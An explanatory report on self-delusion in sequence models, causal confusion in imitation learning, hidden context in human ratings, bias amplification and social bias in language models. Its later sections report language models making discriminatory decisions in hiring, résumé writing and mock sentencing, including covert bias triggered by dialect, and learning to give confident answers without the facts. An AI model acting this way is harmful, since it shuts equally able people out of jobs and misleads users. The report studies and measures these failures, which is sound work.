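A sequence model predicts each step from everything that came before, including its own earlier actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this causes a second fault. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings that don't show where the prize is learns that the expert is equally likely to open either box and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

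The error comes from conditioning on the action, which means treating it as an observation that carries information about its causes. That is correct for an expert's action, because the expert knew U. The model chose without knowing U, so its action carries no information about U, and only the result does. Treating the action this way is called intervening and is written do(a). If o is the result, the two calculations are:

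Conditioning: P(u | a, o) ∝ P(u) × P(a | u) × P(o | u, a)

Intervening: P(u | do(a), o) ∝ P(u) × P(o | u, a)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Intervening leaves out P(a | u), the probability that an informed expert would have chosen this action.

Ortega and colleagues also simulate a gambling machine with five levers. One lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the good lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by giving each lever a 20% chance of being the good one, then pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. Conditioning counts the pull as evidence, as if the expert had made it. This gives lever 3 a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each of the other four 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the probability that lever 3 is the good one rises to 33%. Intervening counts only the result as evidence, which gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so the probability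 falls to 8%.

With conditioning, the model would become more certain that lever 3 is the right one even if every pull of it lost. Each pull multiplies the odds in favour of lever 3 over any other lever by 6, while each loss divides them by only 3. The model settled on a wrong lever in two of three simulated runs with conditioning, and found the right one in all three runs with intervention.

Intervening correctly requires knowing what causes what. If someone put the prize in whichever box the model had chosen, the choice would determine where the prize was, and the model would be right to predict that the prize was in that box.

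The proposed remedy is counterfactual teaching. During training, the learner predicts the expert's action and then takes its own action. An expert who knows U then says what they would have done, and the loss compares the prediction with this answer. The learner's own action stays in the history, so the learner practices on histories in which past actions carry no information about U. It still learns to predict results from the results that actually occur.

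This requires an expert who is available throughout training. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem. If the learner opens a different box from the one in the recording, the recording doesn't show what that choice would have led to. Another recording that begins with the learner's choice may come from a case with a different U.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) prove in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that training on the learner's own attempts has an advantage when the history eventually reveals the hidden variable U. Such learners can recover from early mistakes, while those trained only on the expert's runs often keep repeating them. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes a learner that infers the hidden variable from how its surroundings respond. In two of three simulated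 control tasks, it matched a method that keeps querying the expert, and it came close in the third.

### More inputs, worse driving

A network can learn to repeat past actions even when nothing is hidden from it. Suppose a driver brakes five times in 1,000 video frames, for 20 frames each time. The rule "do what the driver did in the previous frame" fails only when the driver starts or stops braking, so it is right in 990 frames. A car that applied this rule to its own previous action would never start to brake.

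de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that receives a picture of the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. If the developers cover the dashboard, the network has to learn from the road instead.

They tested the effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One network received the normal inputs, while another also received the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. Both predicted the expert's actions on held-out data almost perfectly, and in Pong the network with the extra input predicted them better. But when the networks had to act for themselves, the one with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never matched it.

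They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions was better at predicting driving data held out from training than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, and the experiment was not designed to find the cause of the difference.

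*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the learner in this setting observes everything the expert used but does not know which inputs mattered. This differs from the problem of a hidden variable. Giving the network the radio message would solve the fallen-tree problem, but the dashboard problem requires removing the light from the network's inputs, because the light is a shortcut in the sense used earlier in this report.

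De Haan and colleagues find the misleading inputs by first training one network to work with any subset of its inputs. They then let it act with different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. This took only tens of trial runs in the control tasks, and in two of the three games it restored performance to the level of a comparable network without the additional input. Asking an expert to judge the subsets also helped in the control tasks but not in the games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) offers a method that needs only recordings, for the case where the previous action is the misleading input.

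Researchers still disagree about the cause of such failures. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), some attribute them to feedback, in which the learner's own actions change the situations it meets. The paper concludes that each version of the problem has so far needed its own fix or an expert on call, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one version works for another.

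### What follows for language models

Writers know things that a language model never receives, such as what they intend to say and what they have just looked up. Ortega and colleagues argue that delusions can arise when a model reads its own sentences as if someone with this knowledge had written them. In an example from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), a model wrongly writes that someone called Maxwell is an author, treats its own sentence as evidence and repeats the claim. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the conversation makes the hidden information clear.

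There is little direct evidence. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of randomly chosen buttons and their rewards, with one button repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The model with 27 billion parameters did so 14% of the time. This is consistent with self-delusion, but a simple tendency to continue patterns would produce the same result. Both models are also small by current standards.

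In 2023, the AI researcher John Schulman made a related argument about fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on example answers. The people who write these answers know the facts or look them up. If the model lacks a fact, training still rewards it for giving a definite answer, so it may learn to answer whether or not it has the information.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this explanation. They trained a small model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. Training it only on known facts caused no such fall. So far, these results agree with Schulman's argument.

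They then taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the invented names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", but by only 2.1 points when the names were random codes. The model knew neither kind of place beforehand, so a learned habit of guessing should have reduced accuracy equally. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference between similar names. However, they counted only errors on questions the model could answer before this training. They did not measure whether the model had become more willing to invent answers to questions it could never answer, so Schulman's argument may still be right about those.

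*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that training a model on text it had written and judged to be true improved accuracy more than training it on verified facts. Either explanation could account for this result.

Better evidence that a teacher's knowledge can do harm comes from mathematical reasoning. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review methods in which the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the solution. Such a teacher expresses less doubt, so the student learns to use fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", which mark the points where it might try another approach. In one study they review, this training lowered the scores of models that reason at length by up to 17%, although the same information helped models trained to follow instructions. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that the training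 discouraged self-correction even where self-correction led to the right answer.

How well the student learns depends on what extra information the teacher is given. In another experiment in the review, students scored 59.5 on a test when their teacher was given the final answer, 63.0 when it was given nothing extra and 71.3 when it was given hints about the steps. Robert and Qader borrow a rule from robotics that extra information is safe if the student can work it out from its own inputs. They also warn that many results in this field come from small tests, some with only 30 questions.

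### Hidden context in human ratings

Many chatbots also learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to give each response a score, r. The usual model assumes that a person prefers response a to response b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the ratings depend on hidden context, meaning anything that influenced the rater but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

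Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of value from the mention, while the other 20% gain 20 points. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2 points. But the comparisons record only which response people prefer, not how much it matters to them. Since 80% of the comparisons go against the mention, the response that includes it gets a learned score log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4, lower than the response that leaves it out.

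Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two options, the learned scores rank them by the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they win against the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins 7 comparisons (5 against green and 2 against blue), blue wins 6 and green wins 2. The reward model therefore ranks red first, although three of the five people like blue best.

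The rule also rewards dishonest ratings. If the three people who like blue best pretended to like red least, blue would win with 6, ahead of green with 5 and red with 4.

Ranking options by average value can also give a different order from ranking them by Borda count. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which the option with the highest total value loses because it is never the best choice for any single question. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others. The Borda result assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can represent any set of scores, so real systems may follow it only roughly.

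To test the effect of hidden context, they used a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves has no input that reveals which aim the rater had. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer.

| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
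| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores and a cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row predicts a range of scores for each response, and the range tends to be wider where the raters' aims conflict. It then judges the response by a score near the bottom of that range. This roughly halved the preference for harmful answers but lowered helpfulness by two points. The researchers compared the scores of prepared answers and did not train chatbots with these reward models, so the effect on a finished chatbot is uncertain. Using a low score would probably not help with the Pell Grant, because the low end of the range would reflect the users who do not want to hear about it.

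## How training and feedback can enlarge a bias

A model can also produce a larger disparity than the one in its training data. This is bias amplification, and the simplest formula for it is a difference:

amplification = disparity in the model's outputs − disparity in the training data

A positive value means that the model has widened the disparity, and a negative value means that it has narrowed it.

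### Choosing the likelier answer

Suppose 67% of the people shown cooking in a set of photographs are women, and a model has to name the sex of a cook whose photograph gives no clue, perhaps because only the hands are visible. The best score for "woman" is 0.67. But if the model must give one answer, it will be right most often by answering "woman" every time. Women then make up 67% of the cooks in the data but 100% of the model's answers for such photographs, an amplification of 33 percentage points. The amplification comes entirely from the rule that turns scores into answers, since the scores themselves are correct.

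That rule is also the most accurate one available, and is right 67% of the time. A program that answered "woman" at random in 67% of cases would keep the original share, but would be right only 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the time.

The best-known early measurements of bias amplification come from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model on photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it, and analysed 212 activities. Women made up 67% of the cooks in the training data and 84% in the model's answers. Across all activities, the share of the more common sex rose by an average of 5 percentage points, although it rose for only 46% of the activities.

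Their remedy adjusts the trained model's answers without changing the model. The program labels all the test images, finds the activities whose sex ratio is more than 5 points from the ratio in the training data, slightly lowers the overused answer's score, and labels the images again. This reduced average amplification by 40.5% on new images, with almost no loss of accuracy. The program still labeled 80% of the cooks as women, and complete success would only have restored the training data's 67%.

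### How much a partial clue helps

Most photographs contain some clue to a person's sex. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculate how much the best possible classifier amplifies in such cases. They assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution for each of the two answers, with the same spread. Let p be the share of the more common answer, D the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(z) the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The classifier then gives the more common answer in this share of cases:

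1 − (1 − p) Φ(β + D/2) − p Φ(β − D/2), with β = −log(p/(1 − p))/D

The table applies this to the cooks, with p = 0.67.

| Distance D | Share answered "woman" | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no clue) | 100% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 68% |
| 1 | 79% | 73% |
| 2 | 70% | 86% |
| 3 | 68% | 94% |

Amplification almost disappears when the clue is clear, and it is zero when the two answers are equally common and there is any clue at all. Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, because any classifier with less of it makes more errors. They found roughly the predicted amount in real data. In a diabetes dataset with p = 0.66 and D = 1.15, the formula gives 9 points, and they measured 8 in a simple classifier. A system that reports its score instead of a single answer avoids the problem.

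### Many weak features that lean one way

Amplification can also occur when both answers are equally common. In that case it is a fault of training, and developers may be able to remove it without losing accuracy.

Suppose a model adds up 100 weak features. Each averages 1 in class 1 and 0 in class 0, so they are all evidence for class 1. The correct weight for each is 0.01, but training on a small sample produces 0.03. Averaged over both classes, the excess weight adds 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 to the model's score. Unless the model's constant term falls by the same amount, a case that should get a probability of 50% gets 73%, and the model predicts class 1 too often. If half the features were evidence for each class, the errors would cancel out.

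Leino and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one strong feature for each class and many weak features that all leaned towards class 1. They trained models in batches using stochastic gradient descent, which is also the standard method for deep networks. The models predicted class 1 too often, and the excess grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training examples. Similar models trained by other methods had a smaller excess, so the training procedure was part of the cause.

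Their most effective fix keeps the features that push the output most strongly towards each class and sets the weights of the others to zero. They search for the number of features to keep that gives the smallest bias without raising the training error. In a deep network, they apply this to the last layer. One network, which judged whether celebrities looked attractive, predicted the more common label 7.7 points too often. The fix reduced this to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%.

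This success does not prove that weak features caused the excess. On artificial data built to have this fault, the same fix reduced the excess only from 24.1 to 23.6 points. A standard penalty on the absolute size of the weights reduced the excess to 5.7 points but also lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 71.4%.

### Model size, regularisation and training time

Training can also amplify the difference in a model's error between groups. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares one model trained on two groups with two models trained separately, one on each group. It measures amplification by dividing the joint model's gap in error between the groups by the gap between the separate models. If the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14, and the joint model has errors of 0.12 and 0.20, the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.08 and the ratio is 2. A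 ratio below 1 means that joint training has narrowed the gap.

The analysis uses a much simplified network to get exact results. The network multiplies the inputs by fixed random numbers to produce features, and training fits only one weight for each feature. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The second term, a form of regularisation, keeps the weights small. Within each group, the inputs follow a normal distribution, and the label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. As the numbers of examples, inputs and features grow in fixed proportion, each group's expected error approaches a value given by a set of equations.

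According to these equations, joint training can widen the gap even if the groups are equally large and no input is misleading. The effect depends on several choices:

- Regularisation: a large λ keeps the ratio near 1. As λ gets smaller, the ratio tends to rise above 1 in models with more weights than training examples and to fall below 1 in smaller models.
- Training time: stopping early has much the same effect as a large λ. For models with about as many weights as examples, the gap first narrows and then widens during training, so an intermediate stopping point may be best.
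- Model size: if there are more inputs than examples, amplification peaks when the model has about as many weights as examples. It then declines, but the ratio stays above 1 however large the model becomes.

The theory also predicts that some gaps in error between groups do not close as models grow. Suppose some inputs vary only within the minority group and are irrelevant for everyone else. In some settings, the majority's error then levels off below the minority's as the model gets larger. The gap tends to be larger when such inputs make up more of the total.

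The equations closely matched results on simulated data that met their assumptions. For a more realistic test, Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and gave wrong labels to 5% of the red training images and 25% of the green ones. An image network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Separate networks for the two colours had very different levels of error, but one network trained on both did about equally well on each, because the cleaner red examples also helped it with green digits. The theory had predicted this narrowing, so the test supports its account of how gaps shrink more than its account of how they grow. The theory's simplified network has no nonlinear steps, and real networks may amplify bias in ways it cannot represent.

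### Scoring the answers of English learners

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, measured bias amplification in automated scoring. They used eighth-graders' short written answers to California's science test, each of which human raters had scored 0, 1 or 2. For each of five questions, they trained BERT, an older language model, on roughly 1,400 answers.

English learners got the top score less often than other students. On all five questions, this gap was 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points larger in the model's scores than in the raters' scores, an increase of 3% to 9%. Top-scoring English learners wrote less than 1% of all the answers, so the model learned what a top answer looks like almost entirely from other students.

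The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite top answers by other students in the style of English learners, keeping the scientific content. A second model filtered out rewrites that did not resemble real answers. Adding 20 of the remaining rewrites to the training data reduced amplification for four of the five questions, in one case from 1.35 to 0.50 points, and barely changed overall accuracy. For the fifth question, amplification rose from 1.56 to 1.70 points, but a second measure, based on average scores, improved slightly. These last two changes were small compared with the variation between training runs, so neither is good evidence of a real effect.

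Wang and colleagues used only 1% of the available training answers, to imitate questions for which few answers exist. Amplification might be smaller with the full training set. They also treated the raters' scores as correct. If raters marked down good science because of imperfect English, that label bias would count as part of the original gap, not as amplification.

### How the measure changes the answer

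The same predictions can be described in three ways. When women's share of the cooks rises from 67% to 84%, the increase is 17 percentage points, the gap between women and men doubles from 34 to 68 points, and the ratio of women to men rises from about 2 to about 5.

Different errors can also produce the same figure. Suppose a model classifies photographs of 67 women and 33 men cooking. If it mistakes 17 of the men for women, women make up 84% of the 100 predicted cooks. If it identifies everyone's sex correctly but labels 20 of the men's photographs as "repairing", women make up 67 of the remaining 80 predicted cooks, again about 84%. The score that Zhao and colleagues use cannot distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues measure bias in only one direction, from the student's group to the predicted score.

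A model can show no amplification and still have a much higher error rate for one group. If it mistakes 10 of the 67 women for men and 10 of the 33 men for women, the predicted share of women stays at 67%, but the model is wrong about 15% of the women and 30% of the men.

Ratios, on the other hand, can exaggerate changes in small gaps. A gap in error that grows from 0.001 to 0.003 triples, while one that grows from 0.10 to 0.15 increases by only half, even though the second change harms far more people.

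### When decisions produce the next training data

A small bias can grow over many rounds of training if a model's decisions determine what data it gets next. For example, police discover crimes mainly where they patrol, so a program that directs patrols also influences which crimes enter its records. This is a form of the selective labels problem that repeats with every update.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated police in Oakland, California, using a commercial program, PredPol, to look for drug crime. They compared its predictions with estimates of drug use from public health data. The program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated crime rates.

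*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why feedback can enlarge a bias. Suppose officers discover a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Each year, a program divides the patrols in proportion to the crimes discovered the year before, starting from equal shares. After one year, B gets 52.4% of the patrols, which matches its share of the crime. But B now has both more patrols and more crime per visit, so the ratio of its recorded crimes to A's grows by 10% the next year and every year after that.

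| Years of updates | B's share of patrols |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 50 | 99% |

If the two crime rates were equal, the shares would not change on average. A district that got 60% of the patrols because of past prejudice would keep getting about 60% of them and would still account for about 60% of the recorded crimes.

Ensign and colleagues prove a similar result for a program that keeps all its old records. B's share is still certain to approach 100%, but this can take an extremely long time. If each district starts with 100 records, B will have only about 56% of the total by the time A has 1,000. When a program discards old records, as PredPol does, one district's share can approach 100% much faster.

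A simulation with the Oakland data divided patrols between the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. The one with more incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share rose to 100% when the program used only crimes that police had discovered. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the feedback loop, because those reports don't depend on where police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula gives that neighbourhood a final share of about 60%.

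Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards more records from places that police visit more often. If B gets 72% of the patrols, the program discards 72% of the crimes that police discover there and 28% of those they discover in A. The remaining records again have a ratio of 1.1 to 1. When they filtered PredPol's input this way, its predictions fluctuated around the correct share. The correction assumes that officers discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go, so it may fail if they search people more aggressively in B.

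Human review may not break such a loop. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose among job candidates with the help of AI recommendations. When the AI preferred white candidates, the participants did too, and when the AI was severely biased, their decisions were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. An employer who used those decisions as labels to train the next model would pass on the first model's bias.

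### Training on a model's own output

Developers also train language models on text that earlier models generated. Suppose women make up 67% of the cooks in text written by people. A model that picks words with the probabilities it has learned will reproduce this share on average. But developers often use settings that favour likelier words. If the setting squares the odds, about 2 to 1 becomes about 4 to 1, and 80% of the cooks in the generated text are women. A second model, trained only on this text and used with the same setting, raises the share to 94%, and a third, trained only on the second model's text, raises it to 99.7%.

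Keeping human text in each new training set limits the effect. If half of each set is the original text, women's share of the cooks in the data levels off at about 81%. Generated data can also reduce a bias if developers control what it contains, as the 20 rewritten science answers did for most of the questions.

An AI agent that stores notes on past cases and reads them before its next decision can create a feedback loop without retraining. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this that covers nine characteristics, including race, age and religion, in decisions on matters such as pay.

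### New biases from trial and error

Such a loop can create a disparity even between groups that do not differ. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a hiring game that psychologists had developed for people.

The model advises the mayor of a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, it is given a job to fill, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor, and one applicant from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). It recommends one applicant and is told whether the hire succeeded. Each success earns a point. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model is not told this.

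The researchers sorted the jobs into four classes and measured how evenly each group was spread over them. If p_j is the share of a group's hires that went to class j, the group's stratification is

2 + Σ p_j log₂ p_j

This value is 0 for a group spread evenly over all four classes, 1 for a group split equally between two, and 2 for a group confined to one. The index averages it over the groups and over repeated games. Random hiring gives 0.25 instead of 0 because a few dozen hires are rarely spread exactly evenly over the classes.

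| Who made the decisions | Stratification index |
| --- | --- |
| Random hiring | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

In most cases, the groups ended up in different jobs from one game to the next, so the models were mostly reacting to early results rather than to associations with the invented names. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. When it answered directly, its pattern of job assignments varied less between games than people's did, so some of its sorting may have come from the names or the order of the applicants.

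With a 90% success rate, the first Tufa doctor will probably do well, and a model that then keeps choosing Tufa doctors never learns that the others are just as good. This doesn't lower its expected score, because every choice has the same chance of earning a point, so the scoring gave the models no incentive to try other groups. In a real city, the same habit would shut equally able people out of whole professions.

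Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors, although they usually do better on single-question tests for known stereotypes. Making the models' answers more random had little effect. Telling them to be fair helped some of them, but much less than changing the goal. When the mayor paid a bonus that shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same class of jobs, every model except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would.

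More information about the applicants also helped, if it seemed relevant. In a similar game about where to settle refugees, giving the models each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and the shape of a tattoo. Wu and colleagues caution that if groups really differ in their chances of success, for example because of unequal education, a diversity bonus can reduce the number of successful hires.

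## Social bias in language models

The groups in the hiring game were invented, so the models had little basis for favoring one of them at the start. But language models train on millions of documents that mention real groups, such as nurses, immigrants or old people, and they learn the stereotypes in those documents along with the facts. Researchers measure these stereotypes in several ways, and the results often conflict, partly because the tests measure different things.

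### How predicting the next word stores associations

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (usually a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. As with the recruiters' invitations, training pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the data. If 90% of the sentences that begin "The nurse took off" continue with "her" and 10% with "his", the best predictions are probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

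A language model learns proportions from its training text, which may differ from those in the world. If 15% of real nurses are men but only 10% of the nurses in the text are, the model learns 10%.

A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, because it cannot store a separate number for every phrase. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors because the model needs to make similar predictions from them. "Nurse" can therefore be closer to "she" than "engineer" is, even if no document states that nurses should be women.

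The same process applies to words that have nothing to do with social groups. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) gives the examples of "cause", which often appears near words like "damage" and "illness", and "restore", which often appears near "peace" and "health". People rate both words as neutral, but in psychologists' indirect tests they associate "cause" with bad things and "restore" with good ones.

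After this stage, developers train the model on example answers and human preferences. A common method rewards answers that raters like and penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The best possible result under this rule is

p_new(answer | prompt) ∝ p_old(answer | prompt) × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward for the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model agrees 30% of the time that women are bad managers, and disagreeing earns a reward 4 points higher than agreeing. With β = 1, the odds of agreeing fall by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so the model now agrees less than 1% of the time. Suppose the original model also picks Ben over Julia 80% of the time to lead a workshop on management. If raters like both answers equally, the rewards are the same and the 80% does not change.

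This explains how a model can learn to reject a stereotype when asked about it and still act on it elsewhere. The formula treats every prompt separately, but a real network carries over what it learns from one prompt to others. Later training can therefore weaken or strengthen associations that no rater saw.

### Association scores for word vectors

The best-known early test appears in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, men's names share a key with career words, and women's names share a key with family words. In another, the pairings are reversed. Psychologists treat faster responses in the first round as a sign that people associate men with careers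 and women with family.

Word vectors have no response times, so the test uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A (career) and B (family), the association is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The score for two sets of names, X (men) and Y (women), is

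d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

Suppose s is 0.10 for John, 0.06 for Paul, −0.04 for Amy and −0.08 for Joan. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, the standard deviation is 0.073, and d is 0.14/0.073 = 1.9. The highest possible d for two sets of equal size is 2. If all four associations were ten times weaker, d would still be 1.9, so a high score means the two sets of names are clearly separated, though the difference between them may be small.

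Caliskan and colleagues tested ten associations, most of them from earlier studies using the Implicit Association Test. The list in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) includes associations of flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant words, European American names with pleasant words, and men with science. In each case, the vectors showed the same association as people did. Some of these associations are harmless or reflect real differences in who does which job, so a high score alone does not show that a model has learned something false.

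In *Age and gender distortion in online images and large language models* (2025), Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues examined about 1.4 million online images and videos and the word associations in nine language models. The online material and the models both presented women as younger than men across occupations and social roles, especially in jobs with high status and pay, although US census data show no systematic age gap between male and female workers. When ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men, and when it judged résumés, it rated older men more highly. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) also found that GPT gave women less experience in the résumés it wrote, and that it added markers of immigration, such as non-native English, to the résumés of Asian and Hispanic applicants.

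### Models that pass direct tests

Outsiders often cannot inspect the vectors inside commercial models, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, designed a test that needs only the models' answers. GPT-4 had done well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to tell which of two people was at fault, its answers noted this 98% of the time.

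The new test gives a model a list of words and tells it to write one of two group labels next to each. The score is

bias = share of group 1's words that fit its stereotype + share of group 2's words that fit its stereotype − 1

The bias score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it assigned to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

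Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant bias for all but two, those about Asian and Hispanic names. The models were biased in favour of gay people. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores.

These scores can exaggerate the strength of an association because the instructions force a choice. If a model assigns "white" a probability of, say, 55% for every pleasant word and always gives the likelier answer, it scores the same as a model that assigns it 100%. The same amplification occurred with the photographs of cooks. The model's earlier choices are also part of its input as it works down the list, so it may simply continue the pattern.

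In a second test, the models made decisions. One prompt had the model write short profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for lower-status jobs and candidates with White names for higher-status ones. Across the eight models, decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the bias was weaker than in the word lists. The models refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word-list prompts.

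The bias was much weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. When it was asked whether female students should study science, its answer was yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. The results may therefore apply more to employers who use a model to compare candidates than to those who use it to assess them individually.

When GPT-4 wrote a word list and made a decision in the same prompt, an increase of 1 in the word score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.7. If the odds were even at a score of 0, a score of 1 would mean a biased decision 73% of the time. This link may partly come from the design, because the model made its decision just after writing the list and both tasks covered the same stereotype. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity of the tasks limits how far the result applies to real decisions. They also don't identify the mechanism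 behind the associations.

### Dialect as a signal of race

A prompt can reveal race without mentioning it, because dialect can act as a proxy. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the writers. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death.

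The same models said fairly positive things about Black people when a prompt named the group. Training on human feedback had improved these direct statements but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect. This fits the formula above, since raters are more likely to see and reject an openly racist answer than to notice that a model recommends different jobs depending on the writer's dialect.

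### The extra reasoning that some tasks take

Lee and Lai counted the tokens in a model's reasoning before it answers, as a counterpart to response times in people. They tested five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, on the ten associations from the 2017 study. In one condition, they instructed the model to sort men under "career" and women under "family". In the other, they reversed the rule. The model then had to sort a name such as "Steve".

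Four of the models usually needed more reasoning when the rule went against the stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller differences in eight of them. In most of the tests about race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used about 47 to 67 more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype.

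The effect also appeared for flowers and insects, so the test is not specific to prejudice. A model may need more steps to follow any rule that conflicts with familiar patterns in its training text. The models were also following instructions, so a longer chain of reasoning did not mean that they treated anyone worse. Lee and Lai looked for an explanation in the content of the reasoning but found none.

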